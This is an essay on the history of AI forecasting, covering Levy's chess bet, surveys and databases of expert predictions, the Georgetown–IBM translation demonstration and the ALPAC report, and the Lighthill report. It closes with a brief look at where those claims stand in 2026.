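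More people joined the bet later, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Papert said he would happily bet on a five-year deadline, then put £250 on a ten-year one. The chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki took another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake, bringing the total to £1,250, with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop.

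ChessBase's *Computer chess history* says McCarthy and Michie predicted that a computer would beat the world champion. Levy's own accounts contradict this. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes a bet on whether a computer would beat Levy himself, and he told the same story in the museum's 2005 interview. Beating Levy was a much easier target than the one Simon and Newell had set.

Because the bet was at even money, McCarthy presumably gave the programs at least an even chance, while Levy was "absolutely certain" that he would win. There was a good deal of alcohol at the party, so both estimates should be treated as rough. Levy's confidence came from easily beating a program a few weeks earlier, not from Simon and Newell's failure.

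The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978, against a program called CHESS 4.7. Levy made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate. He nearly lost the first game but had two and a half points after three. In the fourth he tried sharp tactics and lost badly. He returned to quiet moves in the fifth and won it, taking the match 3½ to 1½. He then won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, and stayed ahead of the machines until Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. McCarthy's ten-year prediction had taken 21 years to come true, and Simon and Newell's took 40.

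McCarthy paid up with a friendly letter. According to Levy, McCarthy didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry that the real progress had come from "brute force". This means examining an enormous number of positions with little understanding of any of them. So McCarthy would have been wrong about the method even if a program had beaten Levy by the deadline. Dreyfus was also wrong about the method, since he had thought that chess had too many positions for this kind of search.

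Levy became more confident in computer chess after McCarthy's deadline passed, contrary to the usual story. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979, after the deadline had passed and he had collected his winnings, he was sure that a computer would eventually take the title. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reports both remarks second-hand. Levy had spent those years watching the programs improve at tournaments, and that progress evidently influenced him more than a deadline he had never believed in.

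In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would *ever* beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Asked in 1989 whether a computer would be world champion one day, Garry Kasparov replied "Ridiculous!", in an interview translated from French in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. He lost to Deep Blue eight years later. Kasparov and some of the panel had doubted or denied a correct claim about what computers could do, long after the first predicted date had passed. But Kasparov argued that a machine is only a tool to help a player prepare, and that argument did not depend on Simon's missed deadline.

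### How the claims stand in late 2026

Computers left human chess players behind long ago. They also take dictation, the goal of DARPA's speech programme in the 1970s, on ordinary phones.

In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered another bet. He said that the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed, and that it could eventually read handwriting faster too. Software now reads both very quickly, but nobody has shown that a 704 could have done it. According to a figure Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 Samsung phone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704 at arithmetic.

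Computer theorem proving has gone well beyond what Simon and Newell predicted. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Excluding the proof because of that help, or because Riemann supplied the statement, would require a harsh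 reading of "discover and prove".

Simon's claim that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" is still only partly true. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a very fast rise, but the model still fell short of the professional standard on most projects, and the index covers only remote computer work, while Simon's claim also included physical work such as plumbing.

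Minsky's 1967 prediction was more accurate than Good's because it was less ambitious. Minsky predicted only that few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, which is a fair description of 2026. Good's machine would have to outdo the cleverest person at everything, and no public system does.

The claims about method have a much worse record. Simon and Newell expected programs built from hand-written rules of thumb to find important theorems. Claude is a large neural network that learned from examples, an approach that Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy all passed over. Learning from examples also proved the better method for speech and handwriting. One part of the old approach survived in mathematics. Simon had remarked in 1957 that *checking* a proof needed only a simple procedure, and Lean, the program that checks the proofs, applies explicit rules of logic.

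Good came closer to the right method. He thought designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, and he started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of brain cells act together as units. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer still. In 1961 he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a computer in which no single component had a simple, describable job. That describes a neural network well, though today's networks run on digital machines that Shannon would have recognized. He gave no date, and two years later he expected few spectacular results from simulated neurons for a decade or two.

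### Whether the optimists were typical

Shannon's caution matters because he had as much standing as anyone in the field. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever came. He believed a computer could in principle imitate the brain if the brain is a machine, but said this required an exact description of the brain, which nobody had.

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired the ALPAC committee, heard Minsky's offer to bet on the IBM 704 and asked, "how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy had already told Pierce that his picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce said he was not at all converted. People like Pierce had little belief in the predicted dates to begin with, so missing them could have done little to lower it. Muehlhauser also notes that the great majority of early AI publications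 contained no predictions about how fast the field would advance, and suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write their views down.

A poll partly avoids that problem. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in Nature, reports the 1972 poll mentioned earlier of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. The poll asked when a machine would reach adult human intelligence, when AI would yield useful industrial by-products, and when AI and brain research would contribute to each other. Michie acknowledged that such forecasts had no objective basis and that he could offer only a sample of opinion.

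Of the respondents, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. But AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost nobody in the same poll expected it in less than twenty years. The two accounts probably count people who chose "20 years" differently, since that answer could mean "by then" or "about then". On either reading, the middle respondent expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022, well after the 1980 date Simon predicted.

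Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of these answers had not yet been refuted. The deadline for the 20-to-50-year answers passed in 2022, which lowered that share to 42%. Taken together, the answers look far more cautious than the famous quotations.

It isn't clear who ran the poll or how they chose the 67 respondents. By 1972 the ten-year predictions of 1957 had already failed, and the respondents may have learned from that. The poll is good evidence that Simon's dates were not typical of what computer scientists expected in 1972, but weak evidence of what they expected in 1960.

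The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, a question that historians seldom mention. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, but most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". People who thought such machines impossible would hardly call the risk substantial, so a large minority of these respondents evidently still took the possibility seriously five years after the first deadlines passed.

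### Collections of forecasts

Researchers have also tried to judge the optimists by gathering as many published forecasts as they could find. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Two researchers from the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had compiled the database by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

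The best-known result was that forecasters often put human-level AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups' forecasts looked just like 15 older ones that had already failed. Their data did not support the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

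The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The comparison instead used a column recording how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. Good and several others therefore appeared as experts in one entry and non-experts in another. Sotala (2016), in the same piece, accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding of what the coded data meant.

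Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The share predicting human-level AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small but do seem to differ, and the other AI researchers were among the more cautious.

The similarity to failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1960 could fail by 2012 only if it named a date less than 52 years away, so any set of failed predictions will contain many short-range ones.

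AI Impacts (2015) removed duplicates from the same database and interpreted the dates differently. For a prediction that AI will come within about 100 years, Armstrong's midpoint rule could record 50, while AI Impacts recorded 100. That moved the median forecast from 2030 to 2037. The founders were optimistic even compared with other people who publish predictions. The reanalysis found that the six earliest predictions were all shorter than the median gap of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

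People who publish predictions tend to be optimistic, presumably because those with exciting forecasts are keener to announce them. When AI Impacts compared the database with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. The surviving quotations from the 1950s and 1960s are therefore also biased towards optimism, and are a poor guide to what the field as a whole expected.

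Muehlhauser sorted the database's forecasts by who made them and found that they came from an even narrower range of people than it seemed. He counted 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. Those add up to 75, but he gives the total as 65. The 29 is probably a mistake for 19, because he also says that the three named groups make up about 70% of the total. With either number, the forecasts from the early period come from only a handful of people.

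The database has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, the years when disbelief should have been strongest. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men calculated when computers would match the estimated power of the brain. This reasoning did not depend on Simon's heuristic programs, so the failure of those programs gave them no reason to abandon it.

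## Machine translation and the ALPAC report of 1966

Machine translation comes closest to a fair test of the usual story, because the forecast, the official criticism, the lost funding and the eventual success all concern the same task. Many of the documents survive, so we can compare what the critics wrote with how people later interpreted it.

### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed each one in English a few seconds later. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, had arranged the demonstration with IBM to show that machine translation could work in practice.

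The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents, and six rules for choosing between equivalents and ordering the words. IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) explained one rule using the rank of major general, which in Russian is *gyeneral mayor*. In the dictionary, *gyeneral* had the code 21 and *mayor* had the code 110. Whenever the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

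*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) shows how little the program could do beyond this. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. IBM counted more than sixty of them, and the project's linguist, Paul Garvin, later published 49. Most were about chemistry, such as making starch from potatoes. The journalists preferred the twenty or so on subjects like law and politics, but the team had written dictionary entries specially for those. The program did run as described, and a bigger dictionary would have let it translate more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but it could not have grown into a general translator.

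Dostert said the experiment had "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. On the same occasion, he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", translation in important fields between several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.

The next day's New York Times carried a firmer version. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported that IBM would design a special translating machine and that it should be ready in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the linguistic side.

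The five-year deadline passed in January 1959 without the predicted system. But Georgetown had received no official money for further research until June 1956, so half the time had gone before the full-scale attempt began, and the missed deadline was weaker evidence than it looked. Once the money came, the new team studied the 1954 program for a few months and abandoned its approach. The team still had no such system in 1961, five years after the grant. When it tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output.

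### "The box was in the pen"

The best-known argument against machine translation came from Bar-Hillel. He began working on it at MIT in 1951. When he organised the field's first conference in 1952, he thought he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time.

His doubts were older than Dostert's forecast. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic, high-accuracy translation seemed out of the question in the near future. It would take storage for trillions of bits of information, or programs that became much more efficient by learning, or some of each. (A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, about what a cheap phone holds now.)

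Bar-Hillel estimated that by 1958 the world was spending about $3 million a year on machine translation research. He visited almost all the major American groups that autumn and found many still aiming at what he called fully automatic, high-quality translation, meaning translation done without human help and as good as an average qualified translator's. He argued against this goal in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his survey (Bar-Hillel, 1960).

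The argument starts from a four-sentence story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" could mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. A reader chooses the playpen at once, knowing that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A computer with only a dictionary and a grammar has no information about the sizes of things, so it can choose only by an arbitrary rule that will fail on the next example.

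Bar-Hillel then dealt with two replies. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if one looks at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, but not necessarily for a machine. His colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine that knowledge too. He said this would require a universal encyclopedia, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know endless facts that they have never stored, because they infer them. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. He granted that a machine might make such inferences, but knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones at the right time.

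In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) made claims about the date, possibility and method of automatic high-quality translation. At the start of the appendix, he called it a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future". A few paragraphs later, he wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning of "pen". In the main text, he said he had almost a full proof that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". But he also remarked there that the MIT group's ambitions would force it to study learning machines. He did not believe machines unable to learn would ever translate consistently well, which left open whether machines that could learn might do so.

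Bar-Hillel's argument supports only the claim about method. Macklovitch (1995) read it in roughly this sense, as showing that a translator needs knowledge from outside the text and the ability to reason about it. Bar-Hillel was right about that, and right that nobody could enter all that knowledge by hand, but he wrongly concluded that a machine could not get it some other way.

Two years later he no longer left that possibility open. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He called speculation about learning machines premature at best. It would be hard to find someone so well informed who more plainly denied that something was possible and was later proved wrong.

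His main reason was still the argument about background knowledge, which would have been just as strong if nobody had forecast anything. Disappointment also played some part, since he added that the hopes many researchers had held ten years earlier had mostly proved unrealizable.

Erwin Reifler, who led the Seattle group, believed that researchers would solve the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages before very long. Bar-Hillel disagreed. To show how dangerous such prophecies were, he cited Reifler's promise in August 1957 that a device able to read a printed page at a glance would exist in about two years. When Bar-Hillel was writing in April 1959, the best estimates he knew of still put a reliable print reader five years away. He used Reifler's poor forecast about print readers as a reason to trust Reifler less on linguistics, but Bar-Hillel's argument depended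 little on this because he could judge the linguistics for himself.

### Masterman's reply

Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit answered an earlier version of Bar-Hillel's argument within months. Her first objection, in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (Masterman, 1959), was that English speakers did not understand the test sentence either. Bar-Hillel, who was not a native speaker, had made a trick sentence by reversing an ordinary one, "The pen is in the box". She wanted a fair counter-example to come from a real text, with at least a page of context, and to be translatable by a human. It should also expose an inconsistency in the machine's method, since a gap could be filled later.

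She then offered a harder case, the opening paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War*. She believed no existing program could translate it, because Caesar leaves words out and changes their normal order. But a method using a thesaurus, which groups words by meaning, had handled it surprisingly well. Her deeper complaint was that Bar-Hillel treated language as something like a logical calculus. She followed the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and took the basic unit of language to be a word in its context.

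The objection to the example is fair but weakens Bar-Hillel's argument only a little. He admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, and in 1962 he offered a more natural case, "slow neutrons and protons", where only someone who knows the physics can tell whether the protons are slow too. But Masterman was right that he had moved too quickly from the failure of one approach to the failure of all of them. She also noticed that he was relying on this inference to urge sponsors to stop funding research on high-quality machine translation, including research that followed a theory of language he did not hold.

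### What ALPAC examined

The sponsors were the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation, and in 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce, first met in April 1964. According to Hutchins (1996), two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in its progress. The others included a psychologist, two linguists (one of whom soon left) and an AI researcher.

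The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), gives two grounds for funding. An agency could support research in an intellectually challenging field broadly relevant to its mission, or work with a clear promise of cutting costs early, improving performance substantially or meeting an operational need. Hutchins says that ALPAC rejected the first ground, but this is true only of its verdict on translation, which it judged by the practical aim that had motivated most of the spending. It kept the first ground for linguistics, and it thought researchers should continue working on translation "in the name of science".

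Choosing the second ground, which required early benefits, largely settled the outcome. A project without them would fail even if everyone were sure it would succeed in fifty years, so the committee could advise against paying for machine translation without deciding whether it was possible.

ALPAC first asked whether anyone needed more translation. English was already the language of 76% of the papers in a sample from *Physics Abstracts*, and a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The committee was puzzled that anybody would spend large sums on mechanising "a small and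 already economically depressed industry".

The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so the committee's psychologist, John Carroll of Harvard, ran an experiment to rate human and machine translations. Hutchins regards Carroll's results as the main basis for ALPAC's verdict. They led the committee to assume that people took twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation. Once the committee counted readers' time as a cost, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

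A separate study by the American Institutes for Research tested people on Russian documents that the Air Force's system had translated. Some read the raw output, and others read a post-edited version, which an editor had corrected. The table compares both groups with readers of ordinary human translations.

| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
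| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

By these figures, the machine translations were poor but usable. Comprehension fell by about a quarter, and in the earth sciences editing hardly improved it.

The committee also found that machines saved neither money nor time. The Air Force's machine translations, which people then edited, cost $36 per thousand Russian words, a little less than the $40 for its own staff translators. Outside contractors charged $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per thousand English words. An average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force system, or 44 if it was urgent, while the Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the machine system's delay came from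 editing, production and queues, so a better translation program would not have shortened it much unless it also made editing unnecessary.

ALPAC was less even-handed about post-editing. According to Hutchins, eight of the translators who tried it for the committee found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier, and six saw no difference. In the body of its report, the committee instead quoted at length one translator, Robert Beyer, who had spent at least as much time correcting the machine's output as translating from scratch would have taken. Beyer still thought that "someday, perhaps, the machines will make it".

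### Two disputed comparisons

To show the state of the art, the committee printed translations of the same Russian article on space biology by four current systems. One translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee then printed a dozen sentences in the style of the 1954 demonstration and pointed out that these older ones were more readable.

Hutchins calls this comparison invalid. The 1954 program had to handle only sentences its makers had prepared, while the later systems were tested on an article that was new to them, and two of the four were still experimental. The comparison is worthless as a measure of progress, since it makes ten years of work look like a decline, but it does show that a demonstration can make a system look better than it is. The committee itself described the early samples as "simple or selected" text and "deceptively encouraging",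 which is close to Bar-Hillel's point about successful first steps.

The other dispute is about how much the government spent. ALPAC said that it had spent "some $20 million" on machine translation and closely related subjects in ten years, and historians have repeated the figure ever since. The committee's draft, *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (Pierce, 1965), gave $15 million. Hutchins went through the list behind the final figure and found that it includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $101,250 for Masterman's unit in England, and almost $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that even people at the time did not count as machine translation. Another $11.9 million came from the armed services with no account of who received it, and much of that probably went on computer equipment. He estimates that the US spent nearer $12–13 million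 on American machine translation research, and agrees that the return was poor.

### What ALPAC wrote and what people heard

The committee concluded that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". This was a cautious claim about timing. The committee acknowledged that nobody could rule out a sudden success, though it thought one very unlikely.

The ALPAC report also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who ran the MIT project. Yngve agreed that machine translation served no useful purpose without post-editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical "some day". He said it was anybody's guess how soon researchers could get the basic knowledge it required. Somewhat inconsistently, he added that the economics must wait until they saw whether it was possible at all. The most famous attack on machine translation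 therefore includes a leading researcher's claim that full automation would be possible, with no date given, and the committee did not dispute it.

Readers soon overlooked the distinction. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, opened by saying that the committee was so sceptical of the *possibility* of matching human translators that it did not advocate spending on further research. The caveat about sudden success came much later in the article. Hutchins says the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless. For years afterwards, an interest in it was "almost shameful" and something to keep quiet about.

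The best evidence on whether missed dates caused this comes from Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project by 1967. Nelson reports that Macdonald readily admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on the possibility of *ever* achieving machine translation. He had no obvious motive to blame his own field, so his admission supports the usual story. But it is one man's impression of other people's beliefs, and he spoke of exaggerated claims in general, which would include the flattering demonstrations as well as the predicted dates. In the same interview he predicted "freely usable" machine translation within four to five years.

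The researchers' reputation had suffered before ALPAC reported. In the 1965 draft, the committee felt it necessary to disagree with a commentator who had called the earliest workers "charlatans and crooks". The final version leaves that sentence out.

Some insiders foresaw the misreading. In July 1966, four months before publication, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, wrote in a covering letter that there was a fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well as for short-term work on translation. ALPAC thought highly of computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, and compared its challenges to those of particle physics. Pierce had therefore drawn up a separate proposal to give four or five centres $600,000 to $700,000 each a year, or $2.5–3 million in total, preferably from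 the National Science Foundation.

The letter shows that senior scientists expected funders to overgeneralise from one disappointing goal to related research. Its request was also weak, since Brooks said his committee had not weighed the proposal against the foundation's other programmes and asked only that someone bring it to the foundation's attention.

### After the report

Hutchins credits ALPAC with ending substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, but the decline had started earlier. Nelson reported that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years. Government-funded projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Hutchins says Harvard's project ended in 1964, although Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems,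 and insights* (2008) recalls work on a translation project there in 1966, before it closed.

Some funding cuts came before ALPAC first met, so it can't have caused them. It probably turned a decline into a collapse and made it respectable for agencies not to fund machine translation.

Some projects also survived the collapse. Wayne State University kept its project until 1972, and the University of Texas kept one until 1975, then revived it in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The Air Force kept funding the development of Systran, a Russian–English system descended from the Georgetown work. Work also continued in Europe and Japan. At Oak Ridge, a government nuclear laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations. These cost no less than human translations but arrived much sooner, and a manager there told Nelson that "no one is raving about the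 grammatical beauty". ALPAC had given too little weight to readers like these, who would rather have a bad translation quickly than wait for a good one.

It is unclear whether the National Science Foundation ever funded the proposed centres. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, written for the Air Force by Lehmann and Stachowitz in 1971, reported that few machine translation groups had received any support in the previous five years, and that most of those that had could only update their old systems and dictionaries. Lehmann and Stachowitz ran the Texas project and recommended more money for such research, so they had an interest in describing the field as underfunded, but their account agrees with Hutchins's.

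Their study also shows what specialists believed five years after ALPAC. Most of the 20 experts they consulted did not think good machine translation was impossible. Garvin thought that acceptable translations were five to ten years away with enough funding. Three Soviet researchers, Kulagina, Mel'chuk and Rozentsveyg, expected a good large-scale system in about five years. They rejected ALPAC's judgment outright and argued that the lack of practical results so far was a reason for "an increase rather than a decrease in efforts". Some linguists were much gloomier and said that understanding language properly might take 500 years.

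After another nine years without success, Bar-Hillel, the field's leading sceptic, had become less dismissive. He now said he had used the phrase "high quality" in too absolute a sense, because the quality a translation needs depends on who will read it. He still wanted people and machines to share the work for the time being, but he recommended further research on full automation as intellectually respectable and challenging.

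The specialists' forecasts of 1967 and 1971, which ranged from four years to ten, failed as Dostert's had. These specialists had watched the first set of forecasts fail and had suffered for it.

### How computers came to translate

Machine translation eventually worked by learning from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how often each word or phrase in one language corresponds to each in the other. Statistical systems like this became dominant in the 2000s, and large neural networks replaced them in the 2010s. Today, general-purpose language models translate well, though they weren't built only for translation.

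Almost nobody on either side of the early argument had backed this approach. Dostert and Garvin relied on hand-written rules, and Masterman on a thesaurus. Bar-Hillel warned in his 1960 survey against overestimating statistics, and thought researchers wasted much of the time they spent collecting them. He came closest in 1953, when he named vast storage and learning, both of which current systems use, as the two things that might make full automation possible. Weaver was also closer to right than Bar-Hillel allowed. A modern system works out the meaning of "pen" from many words on either side, as Weaver proposed, but only because it has already learned a great deal about boxes and playpens from other texts, and Bar-Hillel had said a machine would need that kind of knowledge.

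ALPAC defined machine translation as producing useful text with no human translation or editing, and machines now do this routinely. By 2025, human judges in translation researchers' annual comparisons rated the best systems about level with professional translators for some widely used languages and kinds of text. Results are weaker for languages with little written material to learn from. One of Bar-Hillel's warnings still applies. He feared a system that was right 95% of the time and always fluent, because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong.

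## The Lighthill report of 1973

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published an assessment of AI as a whole, whereas ALPAC had judged only one use of computers. James Lighthill, who wrote it, was a mathematician who had never worked in AI. He held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge and had made his name with work on fluid flow and aircraft noise. He finished his survey in July 1972, after what he described as two months of reading and consulting researchers. The papers that Agar examined include an estimate of Lighthill's expenses, for thirty-nine days' work at £12.60 a day.

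The council printed the survey with comments by four other scientists, in a volume usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill described his part as a "highly personal view" and made no costed recommendations. The published text also omits his specific comments on British research, the part most relevant to the council's decisions, so most readers saw only his general verdict on the field.

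### Automation, brains and the bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, for advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines at particular tasks, such as reading print, assembling products or working out a chemical's structure. He thought the council should judge it like any other engineering, by whether it did the job better than the alternatives. Category C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, used programs to model how brains and minds work. Its test was whether the models fitted what biologists and psychologists observed.

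The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill defined a robot as a device that mimics some human functions without trying to replace people at anything useful. The category therefore included chess programs, programs that reasoned about toy blocks, and machines with cameras and mechanical hands. Since this work had no practical use of its own, he thought it was justified mainly by its contributions to automation and the study of the brain.

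Lighthill argued that automation and brain research had different aims. Automation had more in common with control engineering, and brain research with psychology and biology, than the two had with each other. Only a successful bridge between them could make them parts of a single field, and he thought the bridge was failing. He therefore saw no good reason to treat AI as a single field.

The argument depends heavily on the definition of category B. Lighthill put research into how intelligence works in general, in any brain or machine, in B, where that aim did not count. Michie had already divided the field into three parts in a 1965 report for the same council. He drew it as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have copied this map, directly or indirectly, and calls this "a remarkable irony"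 because Michie's own robotics became the main casualty.

### The record of disappointments

Lighthill dated the field from an article Turing wrote in 1947, so he was judging twenty-five years of work. He reported that most researchers admitted they were disappointed, and that publicised predictions had gone beyond what most of them had ever expected. This agrees with the other evidence that the famous optimists were not typical.

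In automation, AI had to compete with ordinary engineering. A British firm had used conventional control technology to build an automatic landing system for airliners, and had convinced the authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. AI researchers had found even printed letters surprisingly hard to recognise. Programs could learn to recognise different people's speech only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. On machine translation, which he called the "most notorious" disappointment, Lighthill relied on the ALPAC report.

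Lighthill also noticed that programs worked when people had put a great deal of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject into them. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. Programs meant to solve problems of every kind did badly. Even the best chess programs played only as well as a good club amateur, and he credited most of their skill to the people who had written the rules for scoring a position.

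Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion that Dreyfus had also blamed. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible paths of five steps and 10 billion of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. He therefore thought that better hardware would not rescue general-purpose programs. Programs that relied on human knowledge to narrow the search did better because they had fewer paths to explore.

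A recent program by Terry Winograd of MIT had revived researchers' hopes. It could discuss a table-top world of coloured blocks in ordinary English, carry out instructions and ask about ambiguous ones. Lighthill admired it greatly, but it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He therefore expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

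### Old predictions and new ones

The most important passage for the usual story is about forecasts that "able and respected scientists", whom Lighthill did not name, had sent him. They wrote that the 1980s might bring "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base" and raised the prospect of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill wrote that when people make such predictions in 1972, "one may be wise to compare the predictions of the past against ...".

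The Lighthill report is the clearest written case of a reviewer using past missed predictions against current claims. Lighthill acknowledged that it might be fairer to judge robotics by its achievements than by its early expectations, but he thought comparing it with those expectations was justified because some people were still making "wild predictions".

The advice was excellent with regard to dates. No machine had human-scale general intelligence in the 1980s, and none exceeded human intelligence by 2000. A council member who followed the advice would have given the 1980s forecast a low probability, so its failure would have given them little new reason in 1990 to doubt that such a machine was possible.

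### How Lighthill's own forecasts turned out

Lighthill looked ahead twenty-five years, to about 1997. The table lists his main expectations, including a few he expressed as judgments about the state of the art.

| Lighthill's view in 1972 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No highly general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge in the 20th century | Right |
| The 1970s are too early to start work on computer tutors that compose their own lessons in ordinary language | Right |
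| Recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" | Wrong by the 1990s |
| Poor prospects for translation programs versatile enough to sell | Wrong in the long run |
| AI splits into separate fields, each tied to its application | Partly right by 1997, since reversed |
| Continued failure costs category B its prestige and then its funding | Right in Britain, with his help |

He set no time limit on his remark about handwriting, so he could have meant only that nobody in 1972 knew how to make a machine read it. The remark was wrong as a prediction for the next twenty-five years, because by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on handwritten cheques, and post offices had machines that read handwritten addresses.

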